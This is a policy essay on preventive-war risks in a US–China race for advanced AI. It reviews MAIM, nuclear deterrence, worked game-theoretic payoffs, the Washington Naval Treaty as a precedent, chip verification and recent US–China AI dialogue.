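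2. The leaders of the state that is behind believe this in time to act.
3. They expect the rival to use the advantage against them.
4. An attack can stop the rival, or delay it long enough to matter.
5. The attack would cost less than submission.

Leaders can act on false beliefs about a rival's capabilities, as the American government did over Iraq in 2003. So a state could attack even if its rival is not close to a decisive advantage.

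### Mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state's bid for superintelligence threatens its rivals because the state could either use the AI to dominate them or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They expect rivals to sabotage any bid for sole dominance, by means ranging from secretly degrading a training run to striking data centres. Since every state can foresee this, none should attempt such a bid. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and claim that it already exists among the leading AI powers.

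Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that the Cold War never became a direct war because neither side could strike first without facing retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on a readiness to strike first. MAIM is closer to Debs and Monteiro's model, in which the threat of preventive war keeps the peace only while rivals can see what a state is building.

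Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend that states make data centres more transparent to rivals, spell out how they would escalate, and build AI facilities far from cities. Distance from cities would save lives in an attack, but it would also make the decision to attack easier. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), mentions the opposite measure, placing likely targets near civilians. A strike on those targets would be more likely to escalate, which can make the state's threat to retaliate more believable.

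### The trap in racing

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons for a rival to attack. People who want the United States to race assume that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. A Chinese government that understood this would see an American project as a threat to its survival. It might risk a limited attack with cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping that the United States would not respond with its full arsenal. Katzke and Futerman do not claim that these assumptions are true, so their argument is aimed only at people who already accept them.

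They see three ways in which a state could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. It might hide its progress, which they think is unrealistic for a project of that size. Or its rivals might expect to win themselves, which requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. Better security does not help much either, because rivals who can no longer keep pace by stealing the research have more reason to attack.

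This list omits a rival that understands the stakes but expects an attack to fail. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to radically transformative AI, in which players who had fallen behind regularly turned to military conflict. This is weak evidence, because the first premise is built into a game about such a technology.

They conclude that both states would be better off holding back. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same. This result depends on the low value of winning alone, which reflects the risks of war, of losing control of the AI, and of a dangerous concentration of power at home. If a state thought that winning alone was worth 9, it would need to be more than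 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back. If it thought that winning alone was worth 10 or more, it would have no reason to hold back.

### Can AI cancel a nuclear deterrent?

An AI lead over a nuclear power is fully decisive only if it removes the threat of retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", such as a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure, from a "strategic monopoly", which would also overturn the nuclear balance. They suggest AI could overturn that balance by making the ocean "transparent" and revealing submarines, finding mobile missile launchers, or building a missile defence that stops any retaliation.

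Fearon disagrees in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. If 1,000 independent steps must all succeed, the operation has a 37 percent chance of success when each step is 99.9 percent reliable and a 90 percent chance when each is 99.99 percent reliable. Without a full test, an attacker would not know which level of reliability to expect.

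The defender can also make the problem harder, and Fearon lists many ways to do so:

- It can multiply decoys and move its forces at random, which even a superintelligence could not predict without the relevant information.
- It can isolate command systems from outside networks and send orders with printed codes. If a cyberattack disabled them anyway, the effect would probably be temporary.
- If the oceans became transparent, it could keep missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai.
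- If missile defences became nearly perfect, it could use undersea drones, or smuggle small bombs into the enemy's country in advance.

Some of these countermeasures are frightening, and Fearon accepts that the arms race would bring new dangers. But he argues that retaliation would remain possible, so a nuclear power could resist coercion on vital matters by raising the risk of nuclear war, however rich its rival became. He points out that the United States' enormous economic lead over North Korea does not enable it to overthrow the government there.

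Rendall and colleagues think this kind of confidence is premature. Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and they compare people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that we cannot compare policies if we may imagine any ability that physics allows. That is a fair complaint about the debate, but it does not make the unknown abilities less likely.

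Timing may be a more practical weakness in Fearon's argument. A country can't redesign its submarine force in a few months, and a rival's AI lead might grow faster than the country's defences could adapt. Fearon acknowledges that how quickly a country could develop countermeasures would depend on politics and organisation.

His argument is also a stronger reason for the leading state to hold back than for its rival to feel safe. The leader would need to be very confident before trying a disarming strike, whereas its rival might act on a modest fear of losing its deterrent. Mueller stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe, even if the disarming strike they fear is technically impossible. Rendall and colleagues add that such fears could make states quick to fire in a crisis that began over something else.

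### What governments believe about AI

Rendall and colleagues see disbelief in superintelligence as one of the main reasons to doubt that a preventive war will happen. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and politicians are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. The same complacency could lead them to neglect the danger of losing control of AI.

Chinese leaders may have less reason for alarm than MAIM implies. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to watch American AI closely and get past much of the security around it, but adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that the current approach based on large language models will lead to superintelligence. According to Mazarr, most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as inventing it. Mueller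 suggests that China could let American laboratories reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. If China planned to do this, an attack would destroy research it hoped to steal.

Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to risk war if its rival's best AI systems were visibly improving themselves at an explosive rate. Mazarr thinks this is unlikely to happen, because superintelligence would emerge in many small steps and at different times in different fields. A government that saw only small steps would have no obvious moment for alarm. But small steps can add up to a large lead, and a government that expected this might prefer to act early.

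It is also unclear what a worried government would do if it could not tell how close the danger was. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* points out that uncertainty about AGI could increase the pressure to act or discourage leaders from taking great risks. The newsletter Import AI describes a dilemma for government advisers. Convincing politicians that AI will transform the world may make a preventive attack more likely, but keeping them ignorant would be irresponsible.

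### Would the leader use its advantage?

A state might be far behind and still not fear attack or subjection, but some American advocates have made it harder for China to believe it would be safe in that position. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that states with superintelligence would have "complete dominance over those who don't". They also quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who that year wanted democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

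The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 to conquer or disarm the Soviet Union, which is a partial counterexample to the fear that a state with a decisive lead would use it against its rivals. But American planners doubted soon afterwards that a nuclear attack would make the Soviet Union surrender, and a decisive advantage would remove that doubt. A promise of restraint made beforehand also faces a commitment problem, because the leading state could break it once it had the advantage.

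The state leading in AI might be the one to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) propose a framework of variables that affect the pressure for preventive war and apply it to three scenarios. They conclude that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

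This ordering is plausible. A state that already has AGI knows that it works and may have better weapons because of it, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to rely on a forecast. The ordering also fits Gilpin's and Copeland's expectation that a dominant state is most tempted to attack while it is still clearly ahead. But it gives the trailing state another reason to act early, because waiting will not keep its AI programme safe if it expects the winner to attack the programme anyway.

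### Too many targets and no clear threshold

In 2025 Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr published a critique of MAIM. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify a war, partly because no obvious threshold marks the moment to strike. A state that struck too early would be starting a war over an ordinary commercial technology, but if it waited too long, its rival might already have superintelligence and be able to block the attack. They fear that the two sides, anxiously watching each other, would end up in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

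The objection about targets is strong against an attempt to end a rival's AI programme, but weaker against an attempt to slow it. If a country's computing power doubled every year, destroying three-quarters of it would set the country back two years, assuming it rebuilt at the same pace. That is well over the six to nine months by which Chinese models now seem to trail, so a partial attack could reverse the lead. However, trained models would survive wherever their developer had stored copies, and the victim would probably retaliate.

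The threat of retaliation against its own AI might not deter a rival from attacking the leader's. Suppose the leader has 100 units of AI capability and the rival has 40. If each destroys half of what the other has, the gap falls from 60 to 30. Mueller compares this to a chess player who gives up a rook for the opponent's queen, and concludes that the leader may have to threaten something worse. But a threat of heavier retaliation is hard to believe if the attack was small or if nobody can prove who was responsible. Covert sabotage is therefore harder to deter than a missile strike, though an operation small enough to stay secret will usually do less damage.

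The objections that intelligence is weak and that there is no threshold are harder to answer. IAPS may be right that Chinese spies could follow the work of American laboratories in detail. But the spies would still have to predict what the next model would lead to, which the laboratories themselves cannot do reliably.

A possible target can also make an attack less rewarding. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for new AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Resilience would reduce the gain from an attack even if the attacker had good intelligence on its target.

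### How bad would submission have to be?

In the worked example, the declining state has a 0.6 chance of winning a war now, and each year's benefits are worth 0.9 times as much as the previous year's. Suppose the state's expected loss from war is 20 times the first year's disputed benefits. On that scale, the loss would be 20 if conventional fighting caused a loss of 1, nuclear retaliation added 100, and the chance of retaliation was 19 percent. All the disputed benefits, present and future, are worth 10, so an attack is worth 0.6 × 10 − 20, or −14.

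If the state waits, its rival can give it at most 1 this year. Let V be the value, from next year onwards, of being overtaken. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 0.9V, so an attack pays only if V is below −15/0.9, or about −17. Keeping all the disputed benefits forever is worth 10 and losing them all is worth 0, so even the prospect of losing them all would not make an attack worthwhile at this cost. To attack, the leaders would have to fear something much worse, such as conquest or the permanent end of their country's independence. If war cost 100, V would have to be below about −106.

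These figures make an attack look better than it is, because the formula assigns a value of 0 to a lost war. If a failed attack left the rival free to impose its will at once, defeat would also be worth V, and the chance of success would matter a great deal.

| Chance that the attack succeeds | Attack pays only if V is below |
|---|---|
| 60% | −30 |
| 40% | −57 |
| 20% | −190 |
| 10% or less | Never |

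In the last row, even a desperate state does better to wait, because waiting postpones submission by a year. In this example, that delay is worth exactly as much as a 10 percent chance of escaping submission, and waiting also avoids the losses of war.

Doubts about the rival's progress weaken the motive further. Suppose leaders put V at −50 if the rival gains a decisive advantage and at 5 if it doesn't. Even with a 60 percent chance of success, they should attack only if they are more than about 64 percent sure the rival will gain the advantage.

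Sabotage has to meet a much lower standard. Postponing a loss of 50 from next year to the year after reduces its present value from 45 to 40.5. A covert operation that was certain to cause a year's delay would be worthwhile if its expected loss was below 4.5. If the operation took almost no resources, the state could accept up to a 4.5 percent chance of nuclear retaliation. On these numbers, Hendrycks and colleagues are more convincing about cyber sabotage than about strikes on data centres. But the saboteur would have to repeat the operation every year, and each attempt could lead to a wider conflict.

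Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power to stop an apparently harmless activity. But they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and think a state might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. In 1962, though, American leaders had photographs of weapons plainly meant for use against their country. A data centre that trains AI models for business customers is a much less obvious threat.

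Fearon's argument applies to both sides of this calculation. Nuclear weapons that can still reach their targets keep war highly destructive and also protect the weaker state from the worst forms of submission. The motive for attack is strongest when leaders believe that their deterrent works now but will soon be useless.

### Taiwan's chip factories

Factories in Taiwan make a large share of the world's advanced chips. China claims the island, and the United States might defend it. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war. Levy's condition for preventive war, an existing conflict of interests, is met there.

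An attack on Taiwan's chip industry could slow American AI without striking American territory. Suppose the United States gets 80 of its 100 units of new chips each year from Taiwan, while China gets 10 of its 30. If production there stopped, each would be left with 20. Existing American chips would keep running, so the loss would come too late to stop a project that was months from success. China would also suffer heavy economic damage, and the United States might join the war.

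Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more of its advanced chips at home so that it depends less on Taiwan. This would eventually remove a single point of failure, but while American companies were still building the factories, China would have a reason to act before it lost its leverage. China might also expect the United States to be less willing to fight for Taiwan once it no longer needed the island's chips.

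Fearon thinks better targeting with AI might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific, which Chinese missiles already threaten, early in an attack on Taiwan. But in general he expects AI to favour defenders, because an attacker has to expose its forces as it advances, and a force crossing the Taiwan Strait would be very exposed.

Mueller points out that if a war over Taiwan began for reasons unrelated to AI, either side might attack its rival's AI industry to put pressure on the rival or to weaken its economy and armed forces. Neither government would need to believe that superintelligence was close. Because they would already be fighting, much of what had deterred an attack in peacetime would no longer apply.

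## Making promises credible while power is shifting

A declining state has less reason to attack if it can believe its rival's promises about how the rival will act once it is stronger. In the worked example of a sudden shift, attacking was worth 5 to the declining state and waiting was worth at most 2.8. Spreading the shift over six years was enough to keep the peace.

Two other remedies leave the shift in power as it is. One is to limit what the rising state can do with its new strength. If some arrangement guaranteed the declining state 45 percent of the disputed benefits in every later year, waiting would be worth 5.05, slightly more than attacking. The other is to penalize the rising state for breaking its promise. Breaking a promise of 45 percent would gain it 2.5, or two and a half years of the benefits, so it would keep the promise if the penalty were larger than that.

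### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War the United States was building what would have become the world's strongest battle fleet, and Japan was spending almost a third of its national budget on its navy. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 battleships and battlecruisers, some of them still under construction. The following February, five powers signed a treaty that capped each navy's total tonnage of these "capital ships" and of aircraft carriers. With a few exceptions, it also banned building new capital ships for ten years.

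| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital ships as a share of the US limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |

Japan's naval staff wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage. The navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, accepted 60 percent because he thought Japan would lose a building race. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to add fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Without a major base west of Hawaii, the American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan. The treaty slowed the shift in naval power and limited what the United States could do with its larger fleet.

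The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did not provide for inspectors. Each country had to tell the others when it laid down a replacement ship and how large the ship would be, and naval attachés watched the shipyards. This worked well for counting battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide. Cheating on weight was easier, though. When the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* needed repairs at Gibraltar in 1936, the British discovered that it was well over the treaty's limit of 10,000 tons. The treaty also left the number of cruisers unlimited, so the competition moved to cruisers until the United States, Britain and Japan capped those too in 1930.

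Many Japanese officers found the ratio humiliating, and they gained influence after the army seized Manchuria in 1931. Japan demanded equality, the United States and Britain refused, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave. The treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. The only penalty for leaving was the risk of a new naval arms race, which Japan then lost. By 1941 its planners expected that by 1944 its fleet would fall to half the ratio the treaty had allowed for capital ships.

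The treaty's effect is hard to separate from that of tight budgets, since for years Congress did not fund even the ships the treaty permitted. Still, the limits on battleships held for almost fifteen years among rivals who did not trust each other.

### Four ways to signal restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use advanced AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They identify two difficulties. The "power shift problem" is that a penalty may look large to a country today but seem trivial once AI has made that country far richer and stronger. The "type shift problem" is that intentions change, either because new people take office or because the same people want more once they can get it. Japan's navy had changed in this way by 1934.

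They describe four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when a government pays and whether its later behaviour affects the bill.

| Signal | When the government pays | Example | Does it restrain an aggressive government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break | Only if the penalty exceeds the gains from aggression |
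| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Building a base abroad | No |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining that base | No |
| Reducible costs | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | A deposit held by a third party | Only if the deposit exceeds the gains from aggression |

Suppose that dominating China would be worth 50 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one, and that either would lose 20 in a preventive war. If a sunk cost of 10 would persuade China not to attack, both governments would pay it, so China couldn't tell from the payment which kind it faced. The aggressive government would pay up to 70, because it would avoid the war and gain 50, while the restrained one would pay no more than 20. A very large sunk cost could therefore indicate that the government is aggressive.

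A penalty or a refundable deposit would have to exceed 50, and someone would have to be able to collect it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States benefited. Other countries might no longer have any leverage. One of their more speculative ideas is to keep many American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies would use the chips remotely, and the host could destroy them if the United States attacked its rivals. The United States might try to seize the chips first, but it would have to strike two targets at once.

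"Foreclosure guarantees" would remove the option of attack. Developers might build AI that lacks the most threatening abilities or refuses to help with an attack even when its own government orders one. Engineers might design weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. A working guarantee would bind an aggressive government as firmly as a restrained one. But developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably, and a rival would need to know that no secret system existed. An AI with these limits might still contribute to research that led to new weapons, or help build a successor without those limits.

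Patell and Guest also propose steps the United States could take sooner, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more control over first strikes. They think no single step would be enough, but several together might be.

They conclude that credible restraint is hard to achieve if rivals are sure that the United States will gain supremacy and want to use it, and easier if rivals have realistic doubts. Suppose China would lose 100 if the United States subjugated it, and 10 by fighting a war that was certain to prevent this. It should attack if it thinks the chance of subjugation is above 10 percent. If it sees a 40 percent chance that AI can give any state such power, a 60 percent chance that the United States would be the state to get it, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then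 use it, the combined risk is 12 percent. If a modest reassurance lowers the last figure to 40 percent, the combined risk falls to 9.6 percent, and attacking is no longer China's better option.

This argument's weakness is that the helpful doubts may disappear when they matter most. If American progress raised the first two figures to 90 percent each, the third would have to fall to about 12 percent. Some of the proposed signals could make those doubts disappear sooner, as Patell and Guest acknowledge, because new rules for AI-derived weapons might lead others to think such weapons were coming.

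### When rivals have reason to hold back

RAND's models ask when two countries would choose to slow down for their own sakes. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give each country a choice between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss of c from the added risk of disaster. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x of coming first, where x is below one half. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore pays if

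(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the left side is 24. If c is 10, each country accelerates whatever it expects the other to do, although both would be better off at the baseline pace. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 30, each prefers to hold back if the other does, but still accelerates if it expects the other to. A country should then hold back only if it is more than 24/30, or 80 percent, sure that its rival will too. If c is 100, it needs to be only a little more than 24 percent sure. Fear of a shared disaster therefore reduces the trust that cooperation requires but does not eliminate the need for it.

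In another version of the model, the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. When c is 10, they can still cooperate if the baseline pace brings better returns in the meantime. With fixed strategies and a 10 percent chance that AGI arrives in each round, the baseline needs to be worth about 1.6 more per round than accelerating against a cautious rival. If the chance is 50 percent, the baseline needs to be worth 14 more. An agreement that holds while AGI seems distant may therefore collapse as AGI gets closer.

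The assumption that one country's acceleration creates the whole risk is questionable. Under it, caution is pointless once a rival has started to race, because a second racer adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the strategies could change if two racers created more danger than one.

Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) is more pessimistic. In his one-round game, cooperation brings the most growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds risks that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse or loss of control. Both models depend on governments believing in those risks, and neither can show whether they do.

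### Halting superintelligence and checking the chips

Halting work on superintelligence would stop the power shift by removing its cause. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that can each race or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each pauses out of self-interest. If they are nearly equal and fear losing the race more than they fear catastrophe, both race. In another case, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

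The paper cites open letters and opinion polls as evidence that fear of losing control of AI is growing, but these reveal little about what the American or Chinese leadership believes. Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The most serious problem is cheating. A country that secretly built one extra battleship in the 1920s gained very little, but a country that secretly built superintelligence while everyone else had stopped might gain everything. Verification would therefore have to be far better than it was under the Washington treaty.

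In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a secure processor to AI chips that could prove how the chips had been used and restrict future uses. Rivals would worry about hidden back doors, so each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices.

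Examining one device in 1,000 would give a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. With 100 compromised devices, the chance would be under 10 percent. Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model might require compromising only one device, which the sample would almost certainly miss. Sampling is much better at exposing a large secret training project than a small theft. The system would also need a way to find unregistered chips, including those made before it began. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop, which may be too long if the power shift is fast.

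### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy relies on resilience rather than on trust in a rival's promises. It draws on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Resilience would make an attack on the US AI industry less rewarding, and the United States would have less reason to fear falling behind if it could defend itself against new AI-enabled weapons.

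Mazarr suggests a similar strategy that adds formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also proposes dispersing and concealing parts of the American AI industry. This would protect the industry from attack but make an agreement on chips harder to verify, because inspectors need to know where the chips are.

One-sided resilience could also make a rival more anxious. If China could no longer damage American AI, it would lose one way to punish the United States for breaking a promise. The strategy is more reassuring if both countries adopt it and progress is gradual enough for their defences to keep up. Mazarr expects gradual progress, but he concedes that crossing a single profound threshold could change the situation.

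### Pacing and the US-China dialogue

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators within AI companies, coordination among developers on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that commitment.

Pacing could narrow a capability gap even if the laggard stayed the same number of months behind. With a six-month lag, slowing both sides from doubling their capabilities every four months to every twelve would reduce the leader's advantage from 2.8 times its rival's capability to 1.4 times. But if only American companies slowed down, Chinese ones could catch up. That would ease Chinese fears, but many American officials want to avoid it. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race*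 (2026), by Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, describes this as a prisoner's dilemma for companies and governments. Zhang and Du recommend narrower cooperation, such as containing AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software, because this requires neither trust nor a slowdown.

The two governments have so far chosen something close to this. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, they announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The US statement calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese one says "AI". In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also aimed to share best practices for testing advanced models, according to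 Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. Trump told reporters that minimal safeguards would be positive, but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). He also said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent confirmed that American restrictions on advanced chip sales to China would continue, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

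An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, which would be useful even between governments that distrust each other. It would not slow the shift in power. The understanding on human control would limit how each side used its AI, but it would be much harder to check than a limit on battleships. An outside observer cannot tell whether a person approved a strike, and a government could remove the approval step by changing its software.

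## Whether stable inequality is safer than rapid change

Naval limits, inspections of AI chips and pacing all aim to slow a power shift or limit its effects. That is worth the cost mainly if a fast shift is more dangerous than a lasting inequality. The argument for this view runs as follows:

1. If the distribution of power stays fixed, some bargain exists that both sides prefer to war, however unequal they are.
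2. A large and fast shift can remove every such bargain, because the rising state cannot commit itself to modest demands later.
3. AI could cause a shift of that kind.
4. Rapid change in power therefore threatens international order more than inequality does.

The first step has an exception, since two states that spend heavily on deterring each other may prefer war even if neither is rising. It also leaves out that two governments can fail to find a bargain both would prefer to war. The condition for preventive war supports the second step. The third is uncertain because nobody has yet shown that a lead in AI models quickly becomes a lead in military power.

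### When benefits match power

*Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) models two states whose relative power never changes. They share a territory or some other benefit, and each can propose a new division, answer the other's proposal or attack. Both know the odds of victory, but neither knows how much a war would cost the other. A state is dissatisfied if it would rather fight than keep its present share. Because war is costly, at most one state can be dissatisfied. The satisfied state makes an offer, and the dissatisfied state either accepts it or attacks. The satisfied state's best offer often carries some risk of war, as in the earlier example of a rival whose cost of fighting was unknown.

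Powell objects to Organski's view that preponderance keeps the peace, arguing that a stronger state will also demand more. A weaker state is more willing to accept any given demand, but it also faces larger demands. Powell uses a model to weigh these two effects against each other.

Let p be one state's chance of winning a war, q its present share of the benefits, and g the gap between p and q. Powell works out the case in which each side thinks the other's cost of war is equally likely to be any value from zero to the full value of the benefits. The probability of war is then g − g² for gaps up to one half, and 25 percent for larger gaps.

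| State A's chance of winning | State A's share of the benefits | Gap | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 0% |
| 80% | 50% | 0.3 | 21% |
| 50% | 80% | 0.3 | 21% |

In this model, equality and preponderance are both safe if each state's share of the benefits matches its odds of winning a war, and equally dangerous if it does not. War is least likely when the two match, whatever the costs of fighting, as long as neither government is risk-seeking.

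In the third row, a weak state holds half the benefits but has only a 20 percent chance of winning a war. If war would cost the weak state half of what is at stake, its best offer raises the strong state's share from 50 to 55 percent, which leaves a 25 percent chance of an attack. If war would cost it 80 percent, it offers the strong state a 70 percent share, and the risk falls to 10 percent. The average risk over all possible costs is 21 percent. Power is fixed and a bargain that both sides prefer to war always exists, but war can still happen because the weak state doesn't know how much it has to concede.

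A fixed inequality can still lead to war, but a mismatch between power and benefits usually starts with an earlier change, when power shifted and the division of benefits did not. Powell notes that this resembles Gilpin's account, in which a leader keeps the privileges it had when it was stronger. This supports the worry about rapid change, because a fast shift leaves less time to adjust the division of benefits.

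Slow change isn't always safer, however. Powell left shifting power out of this model, but one can roughly extend it by treating a shift as a series of separate, unforeseen disputes, each of which brings benefits back into line with power. A single 0.3 shift in power then carries a 21 percent risk of war, while three shifts of 0.1 carry 9 percent each, or about 25 percent together. Smaller steps don't reduce the risk because the model includes governments that would lose almost nothing by fighting, and these may fight over even a small disparity. If war would cost every government at least a tenth of the benefits, the risk is about 12 percent for the single shift and zero for the three smaller ones. Gradual change is therefore safer if war is certain to be destructive, as it is between nuclear powers, and if benefits are adjusted as power shifts.

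Powell also uses his result to explain why statistical studies disagree. Some found that equality was safer, others that preponderance was, and one that equality was safer in the nineteenth century and preponderance in the twentieth. Studies that compare only the power of two states mix pairs whose benefits match their power with pairs whose benefits do not. Carroll and Kenkel's replication fits this explanation, since it found conflict most likely when the state with the fewest benefits was much stronger. But Powell admits that he has no good way to measure how much a state values its present share, so his theory is as hard to test as Organski's claims about dissatisfaction.

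### The record of American dominance

The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States as the only great power, which scholars call unipolarity. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that this arrangement was durable and peaceful because no other state could expect to win a war or a long rivalry against the United States, so none would fight over leadership. Smaller rivalries would also fade, because once the United States took sides, everyone would know who was going to win. He thought the main threat to this arrangement was that the United States would lose interest in it.

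Monteiro replies in *Unrest Assured* that the United States was at war in 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War. Those 22 years make up less than a tenth of American history but account for more than a quarter of the country's time at war. To compare them with earlier periods, he counts "great-power years", where each great power adds one for every year.

| | 1816–1945 (several great powers) | 1946–1989 (two) | 1990–2011 (one) |
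|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per great-power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |
| Wars per calendar year | 25% | 7% | 18% |

The last row, calculated by simple division, weakens Monteiro's case. Until 1945 there were usually several great powers, and any that stayed out of a war added peaceful years to the total. Per calendar year, wars involving a great power were more common in that period than under American dominance. The 13 years also come mostly from one conflict, Afghanistan, which accounts for 11. Kuwait and Kosovo account for one each, and the Iraq war falls entirely within the Afghan one.

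Wohlforth (2012) called Monteiro's measure "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He considered the period the most peaceful on record, whether judged by the number of wars, the number of war deaths or a person's chance of dying in a war. He wrote this ten years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He conceded that his original argument had covered only the major powers, and that it could not explain peace among them without assuming that the United States would choose to stay involved.

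Both men can be right, because Monteiro measures how often the dominant state fights and Wohlforth measures how violent the world is. Neither set of figures isolates the effect of inequality. A war between great powers is impossible by definition when only one great power exists, and the United States and the Soviet Union had already avoided a direct war for more than forty years during the Cold War. Nuclear weapons may explain much of the peace in both periods.

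Monteiro explains the wars by the position of weak states. When there are two or more great powers, a weak state in trouble can look for a great-power sponsor, but under unipolarity it has none. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore." Most weak states give way to the dominant state, but a few have a bitter quarrel with it or with one of its regional allies. These few cannot be sure what the dominant state will do, so they try to arm themselves, preferably with nuclear weapons. If they succeeded, the dominant state would lose much of its influence over them, which gives it a reason to attack first.

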